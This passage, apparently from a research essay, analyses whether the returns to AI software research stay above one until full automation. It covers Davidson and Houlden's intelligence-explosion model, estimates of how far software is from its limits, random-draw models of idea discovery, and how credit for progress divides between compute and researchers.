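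The 1.2 in the table already includes the decline before automation, so anyone who treats it as today's value and then subtracts a further decline counts the same decline twice.

The last two columns differ so much because they measure software in different units. The rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year is for training efficiency, which counts only better training algorithms. The rate of 1.2 comes from the 16-fold yearly growth that Davidson and Houlden assume for software in the broad sense, which also counts the value of more capable AI.

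Either unit works if we use it for both the distance and the pace. Since they estimate the distance to the limit in training efficiency, 0.5 orders a year is the rate that fits a D of 10. To use 1.2 instead, we have to convert the distance as well. They count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so 10 orders become 20. From an r of 1.7, the threshold is then 8.2 orders away, and software covers that in 6.9 years. (The remaining gap between 6.9 and 8.2 years arises because the faster rate also includes improvements made after initial training.)

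The table's figure of 3.4 years would be right only if the limit were 10 orders of magnitude away in the broad measure. Mixing the two units more than halves the estimated time before r falls below one.

### Why the date of AGI matters

Forethought infers from r's eventual decline that r is more likely to be above one at full automation if automation comes soon or if the limits are far away.

The next table shows how much the timing of AGI matters under the straight-line rule, assuming that the limit is 10 orders of magnitude beyond 2025's software and that progress is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The last column uses a range for r of 0.57 to 5.1, which Davidson and Houlden give for when their model starts from today's AI, and puts equal weight on equal ratios.

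| Year of full automation | r by then, if it was 1.7 in 2025 | Value r needed in 2025 to be at least one by then | Chance that r is above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 2028 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 67% |
| 2030 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 61% |
| 2035 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 43% |

Starting from 1.7, r falls below one in 2033. The percentages depend on a range set by judgement, so the drop between rows is more informative than the percentages themselves. If AGI arrives in 2035 rather than 2028, the chance is 24 percentage points lower, even with the same r today.

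In this rule, r falls only as software improves, so the date of AGI matters only as a guide to how much software progress comes first. Suppose AGI needs a further 10,000-fold increase in training compute and training efficiency combined (an invented figure), which is four orders of magnitude. If more compute provides two of those orders, software provides the other two, and r falls from 1.7 to 1.36. If compute grows slowly and software has to provide 3.5 orders, r falls to about 1.1. So r would be higher if AGI came early mostly because of bigger data centres than if it came equally early because of a burst of new algorithms.

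The table also assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace while r declines. That requires research effort to grow at an increasing rate, since each doubling improves software less. If cumulative research instead kept growing at its 2025 rate, software progress would slow in proportion to r, and r would fall more slowly. Starting from 1.7, r would fall to 1.32 in 2030 and 1.03 in 2035, and would reach one after 10.6 years instead of 8.2 (arithmetic). AI systems that take over part of the research could supply enough extra effort for r to fall as fast as the table shows, or faster.

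A gap between full automation of AI research and AGI could matter even more than a few years' delay before automation. Davidson and Houlden's central values are an r of 1.2 at automation and 11 orders of magnitude of progress left before the limit, so r reaches one after 1.8 orders. With the eightfold speed-up they expect from automation, the pace of progress rises from 0.5 orders a year to 4, and 1.8 orders take about five and a half months. If AGI arrived a year after automation, r would by then be about 0.76, well below one, ignoring any further change in pace.

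### If the decline isn't a straight line

The straight line is one of many paths r could take from today's value to zero, so the table compares it with two invented alternatives. In the early drop, r halves with every three orders of progress. In the late drop, r follows r0 × (1 − (x/10)³), so it barely changes at first and falls steeply near the limit.

| Starting r | Orders before r reaches one: early drop | Straight line | Late drop |
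|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 1.07 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 4.0 |

(The early drop doesn't quite reach zero at 10 orders, but from 1.7 it is down to 0.17 by then.)

The shape of the decline matters about as much as the starting value. A forecaster who starts at 1.07 and expects a late drop has almost as much room before r falls below 1 as one who starts at 1.7 and expects a straight-line decline. If r was 1.7 in 2025 and progress is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, r in 2030 would be 0.95 with an early drop, 1.28 with a straight-line decline and 1.67 with a late drop. We can't determine which path r will follow from an estimate of its current value.

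One reason the drop might come early, according to Davidson and Houlden, is that many of the remaining improvements may require enormous experiments, which developers may not have the compute to run. Returns would then worsen while software was still far from its limits.

In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson called his own model too aggressive about how long r stays above one. If r is 4 today and the limits are 15 orders of magnitude away, his model's straight-line decline would keep r above one for the first 11, but he saw a good chance that it would fall below one after only a few. If he is right, a high r today is weak evidence about r many orders of magnitude later. He also told a critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper that r was "quite plausibly already below 1".

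Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks there is a good chance that returns worsen much more sharply as software nears its limit, so he would deduct slightly less for the period before automation. He based this on first-principles reasoning and his understanding of semiconductors, but gave little detail when Davidson asked for more. Davidson replied that the semiconductor evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knows how far semiconductors are from their limits. He guessed that Greenblatt was right if the relevant limit is Landauer's (the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information).

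Other hardware figures also loosely fit a late drop. Forethought reports that r for computing hardware has historically been about 7, and that it was about 5 between 2006 and 2022 for graphics processors, the chips used for most AI. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper estimated that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. If these figures are roughly right, r for hardware was still far above 1 after more improvement than the early drop would allow.

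The 7 and the 5 describe different ranges of products, and Forethought warns that both may be too high, so they shouldn't be read as two points on a declining curve. The commenter also called the transistor example somewhat cherry-picked. Hardware shows that r can stay high for a very long time, but chips could be improved by making their components smaller, and software may have no comparable route to improvement.

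The shape of the decline also affects how far software gets after automation. One reader of the paper reran its model with r held constant until software hit the limit. This raised the chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one year from 18% in the published results to 33%. The chance of fitting in at least three years changes less, with the straight-line decline lowering it by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The path of r matters more than its starting value over ten orders of magnitude of software improvement, but less over about three.

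### Starting the model from today's AI

Davidson and Houlden's main model begins on the day of full automation, so it can account for earlier progress only by starting with a lower r. They worry that this leaves out the effect of earlier, weaker systems. If fully automated research makes progress 30 times as fast, those systems may already have made it ten times as fast, and they would have found many of the easier improvements.

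They therefore built a second version, "gradual boost", that begins with today's AI. AI assistance initially speeds up software progress by 10%. Its effect then grows steadily over five years to the full speed-up from automation, which they estimate at 2 to 32 times, with 8 as the central value. Since this version simulates the run-up to automation, r starts at 1.7 with no deduction. The distance to the limit is 14 orders of magnitude.

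| Progress within a short period | Main model | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress in one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 24% |

The second version accounts for used-up improvements by simulating the run-up, yet it gives a higher probability of rapid progress than the main model. Davidson explained, in the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, that the main model had already allowed for these improvements by using a lower r and a shorter distance to the limit. The second version removes both adjustments, and removing them had a bigger effect than simulating the run-up. With the parameters unchanged, simulating the run-up gives slower progress than the main model.

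On this version's central assumptions, r falls below one before AI reaches full automation, despite the higher chances. If r starts at 1.7 with 14 orders of magnitude of software progress remaining, it reaches one after 5.8 orders of magnitude, or about 11.5 years of progress at the recent pace. If the pace rises steadily from 1.1 to 8 times its usual rate over five years, that progress takes about three and a half years. This calculation ignores the additional feedback from better software.

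The allowance of three orders of magnitude for the run-up looks far too small. A steady rise to eight times the usual pace would produce about 11 orders of magnitude in five years if nothing slowed it down. Even a final speed-up of about 3.5 times would bring r down to one by the end of the five years. With a final speed-up of only 2 times, the bottom of their range, r would still be about 1.23.

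These results depend on AI assistance growing steadily. If AI added only 10% to the pace for four years and the rest of the eightfold speed-up came during the fifth, software would improve by about 4.5 orders of magnitude before automation, and r would end at about 1.16. A late, sudden speed-up leaves more improvements still to be made when AI takes over the research and closes the feedback loop, so r is higher at that point.

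## How far is AI software from its limits?

Under the straight-line rule, the progress left before r reaches one is proportional to the distance to the effective limits, so doubling that distance doubles the number of orders of magnitude left. The same is true of any rule in which r depends only on its starting value and the share of the distance already covered, although the share at which r reaches one depends on the shape of the curve.

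The limit also matters a lot to forecasts of what happens after automation. When one reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper removed the limit from their simulation, the estimated chance of ten years of AI progress happening in one year rose from 18% to about 60%.

### The comparison with human learning

Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI research is fully automated, software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits. They first estimate how far AI training will be from the efficiency of human learning, then how far human learning is from the limits.

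They assume that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. For the first AI that can do all AI research, they assume a training run of 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. They also assume that this AI gets as much research done per operation as a human expert. The AI then needs 10,000 times as much compute as a person to learn the same job, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. They widen this to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude because the figures for the brain and the training run are both uncertain.

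Other comparisons use the same human figure but get different gaps because they assume different training runs. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assumed 10^29 operations, their guess for a future GPT-6, and got a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, also puts the gap for language models at very roughly 5. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 10^36 operations, from Davidson's 2023 estimate for training AGI, and gets 12.

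If the training run is larger when automation happens, the gap is wider and more software progress remains. This is another reason to expect a higher r if AGI comes mostly from bigger data centres.

The brain is the best evidence about the limits of AI software, because it shows that a physical system can learn an expert's job with roughly 10^24 operations. It doesn't show that AI chips can do the same. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while researchers with a fixed stock of chips can improve only the software. The 10^24 figure also leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain at birth.

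### Beyond the human brain

Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's.

| Source of further gains | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | Calculation from a scaling law for language models |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Rough count of hours |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
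| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

The largest item relies on the Chinchilla result that a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each of its parameters. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets about 10^9 in thirty years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on the chess estimate of r, extrapolated the Chinchilla formula to these figures and found that a smaller model with more data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a completely different law, but they find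 it plausible that people don't live long enough to train their brains fully.

A human expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning, while an AI could spend all 24, which gives a factor of three. For human variation, they estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then correspond to a tenfold increase in computation.

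The other four items have reasons behind them, but no calculation of their size:

- AI could prepare far better teaching material than people learn from today.
- Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse adjusts only to its neighbours, while AI training can update a whole network at once.
- Evolution searches blindly, and the human genome can't hold a learning algorithm longer than about 10^9 bits.
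- Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of talking.

Multiplying the low ends of all seven ranges gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and worried about counting some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. The four guesses supply about half of the orders of magnitude at each end, 2 of the 4 and 7 of the 14 (calculated from the ranges).

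Davidson and colleagues had earlier estimated 9 to 17 orders of magnitude in total, with a midpoint of 13, in what they called a rough research note. Two judgement calls account equally for the drop to the later midpoint of 11. The later estimate assumes a smaller training run and a lower high end for the gains beyond the brain.

### The dispute over the evidence

A critic in the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper asked why the gain from better data should be at most 300-fold, rather than 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. Known physical limits barely constrain such numbers. The critic said the paper contained "no evidence—not even informal argument" about where the limits are, and that its formal presentation would mislead readers who didn't check.

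Davidson agreed with much of this. He had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He called the item for better learning algorithms especially ungrounded, since it stands in for every improvement that nobody has thought of. He also said that the uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions. But he rejected the claim that there was no evidence. He argued that the comparison with human learning could have shown a much larger or smaller gap, and that the interviewees might have suggested no big improvements beyond the brain. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

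The critic seems right about the high end, since nothing in the paper rules out a limit 20 or 30 orders of magnitude away. The evidence is better at the low end, where the brain is an actual example. The low end also matters most for whether r falls below one before AGI. The next table shows how far away the limit has to be for r to stay above one until full automation. It uses the straight-line rule and Davidson and Houlden's allowance of three orders of magnitude of software progress before automation.

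| r today | Distance to the limit needed at automation |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | More than 4.3 orders |
| 1.4 | More than 7.5 orders |
| 1.2 | More than 15 orders |
| 1.07 | More than 43 orders |

If r is 1.7 today, any distance to the limits in the published range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is enough to keep it above one until automation. If AI could match the efficiency of human learning but never exceed it, the distance would be 4 orders of magnitude, and r would fall just below one, to 0.97. If r is 1.2 today, only a distance at the very top of the published range would keep it above one. Better evidence about the limits would help most if r is currently around 1.4, because the distance needed is then well inside the range.

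### Less compute or higher performance

Better AI software lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, or higher performance with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, measures both. To measure compute savings, it looks for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute. To measure performance gains, it compares models from different dates whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a given level.

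Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is for how much performance could rise, and they think there could be much less room to cut compute. If compute could be cut by 16 orders, a training run of 10^28 operations would shrink to 10^12 and still produce an AI that can do all AI research. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would finish the training in a thousandth of a second, which seems implausible. Even with a cut of 11 orders, the midpoint of the range, it would take less than two minutes.

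Besiroglu's calculation, however, is about matching the brain's performance with less compute. It has more mathematics behind it than the other components, but to include it in the total, we have to assume that the gain is equally large when the aim is higher performance.

That assumption is doubtful, because most of the training gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced grew with scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper, cites a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who use a better algorithm to save compute train at a smaller scale, where an advantage like this shrinks. Greater efficiency also doesn't guarantee higher performance, according to the same paper. The compute needed to score 50% on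 a test could keep falling while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

This affects r because some of the evidence for its current value comes from measurements at fixed performance, such as OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for image recognition. If the limit is closer for gains at fixed performance, r measured that way will fall faster than the straight-line rule predicts from a distance of 10 or 14 orders of magnitude. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires high returns to both efficiency and capability. The returns to efficiency would then probably fall below one first.

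### GATE's lower ceiling

*GATE* puts the maximum efficiency of AI software at between 50 times and 100 million times its level at the start of 2025, or 1.7 to 8 orders of magnitude. The default is 10,000 times, although a heading in the same appendix gives 100,000. Davidson and Houlden's range, starting from today's AI, is 9 to 19 orders of magnitude, so the two ranges don't overlap.

Part of the difference is one of definition. GATE's ceiling applies to the current paradigm of deep learning, while Davidson and Houlden allow for learning algorithms unlike any in use. But two of the three arguments that GATE offers for its range point to limits above the top of it:

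- **Image recognition.** A theorem gives the minimum number of parameters that a model needs to fit data smoothly. From this, GATE calculates that 10^11 operations might be enough to train a system that actually took 4 × 10^21, a saving of about 10 orders. The calculation allows for only one picture per category, so the real minimum may be far higher.
- **The human brain.** The comparison with 10^36 operations gives 12 orders.
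- **Past progress.** Algorithms have improved by about 4 orders since 2014, and GATE considers another 4 more likely than not.

The default matches only the argument from past progress. That argument is about how much more progress we can reasonably expect, so 4 orders of magnitude looks more like a cautious minimum than a central estimate of the limit. GATE gives no separate argument for a 50-fold limit.

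The table applies the straight-line rule to both ranges, starting from an r of 1.7 in 2025 and assuming progress of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

| Limit, relative to 2025 | Orders of magnitude | Improvement before r reaches one | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times (GATE, low) | 1.7 | 5-fold | 2026 |
| 10,000 times (GATE, default) | 4 | 44-fold | 2028 |
| 100 million times (GATE, high) | 8 | 2,000-fold | 2031 |
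| Davidson and Houlden, low | 9 | 5,100-fold | 2032 |
| Davidson and Houlden, central | 14 | 580,000-fold | 2036 |

If AI software can improve at most 50-fold, r falls by one for each order of magnitude of progress and would already be below one. Software could never provide the three orders of magnitude of progress that Davidson and Houlden expect before full automation. More compute would have to make up the difference, and r would be close to zero by then.

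GATE's own rule slows growth even more at the start. It multiplies the growth rate of software by the share of the distance to the limit that remains, again measured in orders of magnitude. When the limit is 50 times away, each 1% improvement in software uses up about 0.26% of the remaining distance and slows growth by the same percentage. This adds 0.26 to beta. For human researchers, GATE starts from a lambda of 0.4 and a beta of 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25 without any limit. In 2025, r falls to 0.69 with a limit 50 times away, 0.93 with the default limit, and 1.07 with the highest limit (all calculated from GATE's formula). With these starting values of lambda and beta, r is above one today only if the limit is more than about 5.4 orders of magnitude away.

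A limit as low as 50-fold should be fairly easy to refute. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. At the fastest rate, software would have improved more than 50-fold before the end of 2025. At the slowest, it would have improved about 7-fold by October 2026 and would reach 50-fold only in mid-2028, so this limit can't yet be ruled out if the slowest estimate is right.

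## Why might improvements become harder to find at an increasing rate?

Even while software is far from its limits, r falls if each doubling of software makes the next one harder by a growing factor. Whether that happens depends largely on how common big improvements are among untried ideas.

### Research as repeated draws

US research employment grew sixfold over four decades while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. To explain this, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) models research as a series of random draws from a probability distribution of ideas of varying quality. Producers use only the best idea found so far, so a new idea matters only if it is better than all the earlier ones.

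Finding an idea better than all previous ones gets harder over time, whatever the distribution of ideas looks like. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares it to weather records: after K days of measurements, the chance that the next day is the hottest yet is about 1/K. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of improvements from K ideas, which Kortum showed in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) is close to ln K + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers can expect about 7.5 improvements from 1,000 ideas and 14.4 from a million. By this formula, each doubling of cumulative research brings about 0.7 improvements, whether early or late.

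Since the number of improvements per doubling doesn't change, r depends on their size. It stays constant if the average percentage improvement stays the same, and falls if that average shrinks.

Kortum proves that improvements keep the same average size only if ideas follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of ideas better than x is x^(−a). The quality of the best of K ideas then grows in proportion to K^(1/a), so r = 1/a. The Pareto distribution also gives the law of motion that forecasters use for software, with lambda = 1 and beta = a.

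A theorem in Jones's paper implies, more generally, that r depends on how much rarer better ideas are. If ideas that are 1% better than the current best are 0.8% rarer, r is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Under a Pareto distribution, that percentage stays the same as ideas improve, so r is constant. If the distribution has a thinner tail, meaning fewer exceptionally good ideas, each further 1% improvement makes ideas rarer by a larger percentage than the last, so r falls.

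### Efficiency or its logarithm

Suppose the efficiency of each idea follows an exponential distribution, a common shape with a thin tail. Jones shows that the best of K ideas then grows in proportion to ln K, which makes r equal to 1/ln K. This means r falls below one after three ideas and to 0.14 after 1,000. Most estimates of r for AI software are around one or higher, so an exponential distribution can't describe it well.

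If the exponential distribution applies to the logarithm of efficiency instead, multiplying efficiency by a given factor always makes ideas rarer by the same proportion. Efficiency then follows a Pareto distribution, as both Kortum and Jones point out, so r is constant. Since the same thin-tailed distribution can make r collapse on one scale and stay constant on the other, anyone who argues that r will fall because great ideas are rare has to specify the scale. The logarithmic scale seems more natural for software, since developers usually describe an improvement by the factor or percentage of compute it saves.

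The next table compares four distributions, using values calculated from Jones's theorem. The first three start with an r of 1.5 after 1,000 ideas, but the fourth cannot start that high.

| Distribution of ideas | r after 1,000 ideas | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of efficiency is exponential (Pareto) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve | 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
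| Logarithm of efficiency has a limit, 10 orders of magnitude away | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Efficiency itself is exponential | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

If cumulative research doubles 1.24 times a year, the rate Tadepalli gives for staff at the leading laboratories, it would grow 1,000-fold in about eight years. Over that time, r would fall from 1.5 to about one in both the second and third rows, and software would improve more than 4,000-fold, compared with about 32,000-fold under the Pareto distribution.

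The bell curve has no upper limit, so r can fall below one even if software could keep improving forever. A fall in r therefore wouldn't show that software was close to its limits. The decline in r also slows under a bell curve, with the first thousandfold increase in research lowering r by 32% and the second by about 20%.

The third row follows Davidson and Houlden's straight-line rule exactly. Random draws produce that rule only if, among ideas that beat the current best, the share that get further than a fraction f of the way to the limit is (1 − f)^n. Here n is about 15, so about one such idea in 42,000 would get at least halfway. The straight-line rule is therefore possible, but there is no evidence that AI ideas follow this distribution.

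Combining old ideas could make up for a thin tail. If researchers can include or leave out each of N techniques, there are 2^N combinations, or about a million for 20 techniques and a billion for 30. Jones shows that if researchers learn how good every combination is, the best one improves in proportion to N even when efficiency follows an exponential distribution. In that case r, measured against the number of techniques, is one. For a bell curve it is 0.5. But the number of combinations doubles with each new technique, and AI researchers have to test many of them by experiment, so they could try only a tiny share.

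### When parts of the software level off

A single pool of ideas is a poor description of AI software. If r were 1.5, a typical improvement would work out to about 4.5-fold, far bigger than the gain from most changes to an AI model. Kortum's model also works only if r is below one, because otherwise the average idea would be infinitely good.

It is more realistic to treat software as many parts whose gains multiply, such as the model's design, its training data, its fine-tuning and the tools around it. Forethought notes that gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from improvements made after initial training. When gains multiply, the parts' values of r add up. To use invented figures, if software had 17 parts, each with an r of 0.1, its overall r would be 1.7. So r can exceed one even if no part has a supply of spectacular ideas.

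The value of r can also fall as individual parts reach their limits. If seven of the 17 parts stopped improving, r would drop to one. Moving their researchers to the other ten parts would give a one-time gain, but those parts would still get the same number of doublings from each further doubling of research. To keep r at 1.7, researchers would have to find a new part to improve each time an old one levelled off.

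Davidson and Houlden raise r by a factor of 1.45 to account for improvements made after initial training, but they warn that these improvements may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model doesn't change. If the gains ran out completely, their estimate of r would fall from 1.7 to 1.17, a drop about as large as their whole deduction for returns that worsen before automation.

Developers may be exhausting the sources of their recent progress. A commenter on an Epoch AI newsletter lists several from the past five years: initial training, data from human feedback, simulated environments for reinforcement learning, and extra compute when a model runs. The commenter thinks many of these are approaching diminishing returns, and expects that by the time AI automates AI research, developers will have spent tens of billions on training environments for every kind of knowledge work,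 leaving fewer easy gains. The comment is informal and includes no measurements. The same history could also support the opposite forecast, since a new source of progress has appeared each time a slowdown seemed likely.

### Gains that developers can make only once

Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up. Developers removed duplicated text from the web pages they train models on, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

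Both changes removed waste, so their gains are limited by how much waste there was. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the training text were duplicates. Removing them would save at most a quarter of the training compute, a gain of 1.33 times, and a second pass would save nothing. Once a model's size and data are in the best proportion, adjusting them further can only make training less efficient.

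However, these examples don't show that r is falling, because researchers can find any given idea only once even when r is constant. Tadepalli uses the examples to explain why beta is positive, in a model where beta never changes. One-off gains lower r only if each successive doubling of research yields fewer new ones.

Gains from fixing large mistakes could make past estimates of r a poor guide to the future. As an invented example, suppose efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for ten years, which is 13.2 doublings, and this implied an r of 1.4. If fixing one mistake produced two of those doublings, r would have been 1.19 without it. Whether 1.19 is the better forecast depends on whether researchers will find more mistakes of that size, which is hard to predict because they generally recognise such a mistake only when they fix it.

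### Easy improvements used up before full automation

AI systems that can do only part of the research may find many of the easier improvements before full automation. Partly for this reason, Davidson and Houlden lower both r and their estimate of how much full automation would initially speed up software progress. They use a central value of 8 times for the speed-up, although most of their numerical estimates were between 10 and 28 times.

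Ordinary diminishing returns produce a smaller initial speed-up. With a beta of 0.25, software that is 1,000 times better improves 5.6 times more slowly for the same research effort (1,000^0.25 ≈ 5.6), even if r hasn't changed.

For r to fall, the remaining improvements must also get harder to find at an increasing rate. In the model of random draws, it doesn't matter whether humans or AI systems have the ideas, because both add to cumulative research. Under a Pareto distribution, the contribution of early AI systems would leave r unchanged. If ideas followed the bell curve or the distribution with a limit, a tenfold increase in cumulative research would lower r from 1.5 to about 1.3.

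But AI systems may not draw ideas at random. Early ones will probably be best at improvements that are quick to test and easy to score, such as making code run faster. If they use up these improvements and leave the ones that require long experiments or careful judgement, the remaining work will be harder than the amount of past research would suggest. r could then fall by the time of full automation, even if ideas as a whole followed a Pareto distribution. Existing estimates of r can't be used to test this, because they don't separate improvements by how easy they are to check.

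### More researchers pursuing the same ideas

Lambda can also fall, and r falls in proportion to it. If r is 1.2 and lambda is 0.6, lambda only has to drop to 0.5 to bring r down to 1.

For an illustration, suppose there are 100 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked.

| Researchers | Different ideas they try, on average | Lambda for the latest doubling |
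|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | – |
| 100 | 63 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 87 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 98 | 0.18 |

As more researchers work from the same list of promising ideas, more of them repeat each other's work, which lowers lambda. If r was 1.4 while the number of researchers grew from 50 to 100, it would be 0.92 while the number grew from 100 to 200, even if beta didn't change. But if the number of promising ideas grew as fast as the number of researchers, the share of repeated work would stay the same and lambda wouldn't fall.

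Competing laboratories are likely to duplicate work because they keep many of their results secret. But this lowers r only if the share of duplicated work increases. Suppose ten equally large laboratories always make the same discoveries. Nine-tenths of their research is wasted, but if each doubles its staff, the number of different ideas they try still doubles. If ten more laboratories of the same size join them and also make the same discoveries, total research doubles but the number of different ideas stays the same. So r is more likely to fall if research grows through new laboratories than if the existing ones expand.

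Full automation could change lambda abruptly. Copies of one AI system may tend to have the same ideas, which would make them duplicate more work than an equally large group of people. The duplication would be easier to fix than a shortage of ideas, since a developer could assign each copy a different task.

### Does r fall over time in other fields?

Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like the average field, where returns diminish more steeply. But r could be lower in other fields without falling in software, because each field could have its own constant r, depending on how rare its best ideas are. To support their forecast, we would need evidence that r has fallen within individual fields.

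| Evidence | r | Does it show a trend within one field? |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | No, it is one average |
| US economy (Epoch AI's replication) | 0.25 | No, it is another average for the economy |
| Computing hardware over its history | About 7 | No, it is one average |
| Graphics processors, 2006 to 2022 | About 5 | Only if we treat them as a later stage of computing hardware |
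| Families of algorithms (Sherry and Thompson) | About 4 for the median, very roughly | No, it compares average rates of progress |

Even the frequent data on the chess engine Stockfish have produced only a single estimate of r for the whole period.

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find. Their r of 0.32 implies that each doubling of productivity takes about 8.7 times as much research as the one before. But that factor is the same for every doubling, so the result isn't evidence that r falls. If software became like the average of the economy, r would fall from 1.7 to about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden subtract 0.5, a little over a third of that drop.

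The historical trends behind Kortum's model are evidence against a falling r in the economy as a whole. Research employment grew sixfold over four decades, or about 4.6% a year, while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. If r had fallen substantially, productivity growth should have slowed. Kortum's and Jones's models both imply a constant r in the long run, though they differ on the distribution of ideas. Kortum's model predicts a steady number of valuable new ideas each year, while Jones argues that the rising numbers of patents and academic publications fit a growing stream of smaller ideas.

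An economy can start new industries when returns in the old ones worsen, so its r could stay constant even if r fell in every individual field. AI research can make a similar shift only by finding new parts of the software to improve.

The economy's r may also be measured too poorly for comparison. Dividing productivity growth by research growth assumes that research causes all productivity growth. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of the effect of research on productivity generally imply a ratio below 0.1. Using such estimates, he calculates that industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth. The estimates for AI software use the same kind of division, so they could also be too high.

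In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied many families of algorithms over several decades. According to Forethought's summary of their results for large problems, close to half of the families barely improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

Some families of algorithms may have stopped improving because little room was left. For example, sorting a list of n items by comparing pairs takes at least about n log2 n comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, one of the oldest methods, already comes close to that limit. But we can't tell from average rates whether a family improved quickly and then stopped or never improved much. The rates also don't account for how much research went into each family, so some may have made little progress because few people worked on them. Still,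 the results show that progress in software can nearly stop, which is a reason to doubt that every part of AI software will keep improving.

Software's high estimated r might also be partly due to chance. If forecasters pay attention to AI software because it has recently improved unusually fast, luck or measurement error may have inflated their estimates, and we should move them towards the average for other fields. This would lower our estimate of today's r, but it wouldn't mean that r will fall between now and AGI.

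Computing hardware is the best counterexample to the idea that r in every field drifts towards the average. After decades of improvement, hardware's r is about 7, if that estimate is roughly right, which is more than 20 times the economy's. Even if the lower figure for graphics processors reflects a decline, hardware's r would still be far above one. The same proportional fall would take software's r from 1.7 to 1.2, or from 1.4 to one.

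## Would r fall if compute stopped growing so fast?

Most estimates of r come from years when AI developers were adding researchers and chips at the same time. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, crediting all of it to the researchers overstates what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that this confound biases estimates of r upwards. The bias could matter well before AGI, since regulation or limits on energy or chip supply could slow compute growth at any time.

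Growing compute could have helped researchers in two ways. They could test more ideas each year by running more experiments. They could also train larger models than anyone had before. Some methods show most of their value only in large models, so each new scale gave researchers more methods worth trying. A lab whose compute stopped growing would lose both benefits.

### Dividing the credit at OpenAI

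Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models uses the number of published papers as the measure of research input. They also made a second calculation that gives compute explicit credit, using OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of g means that a quantity multiplies by e^g each year:

- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
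- Its staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- The training efficiency of language models grew at 1.1, or threefold a year.

Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight in research input and staff one-third. With these weights, research input grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15. The next table uses these figures to calculate r in three ways.

| Assumption | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
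| Staff get all the credit | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
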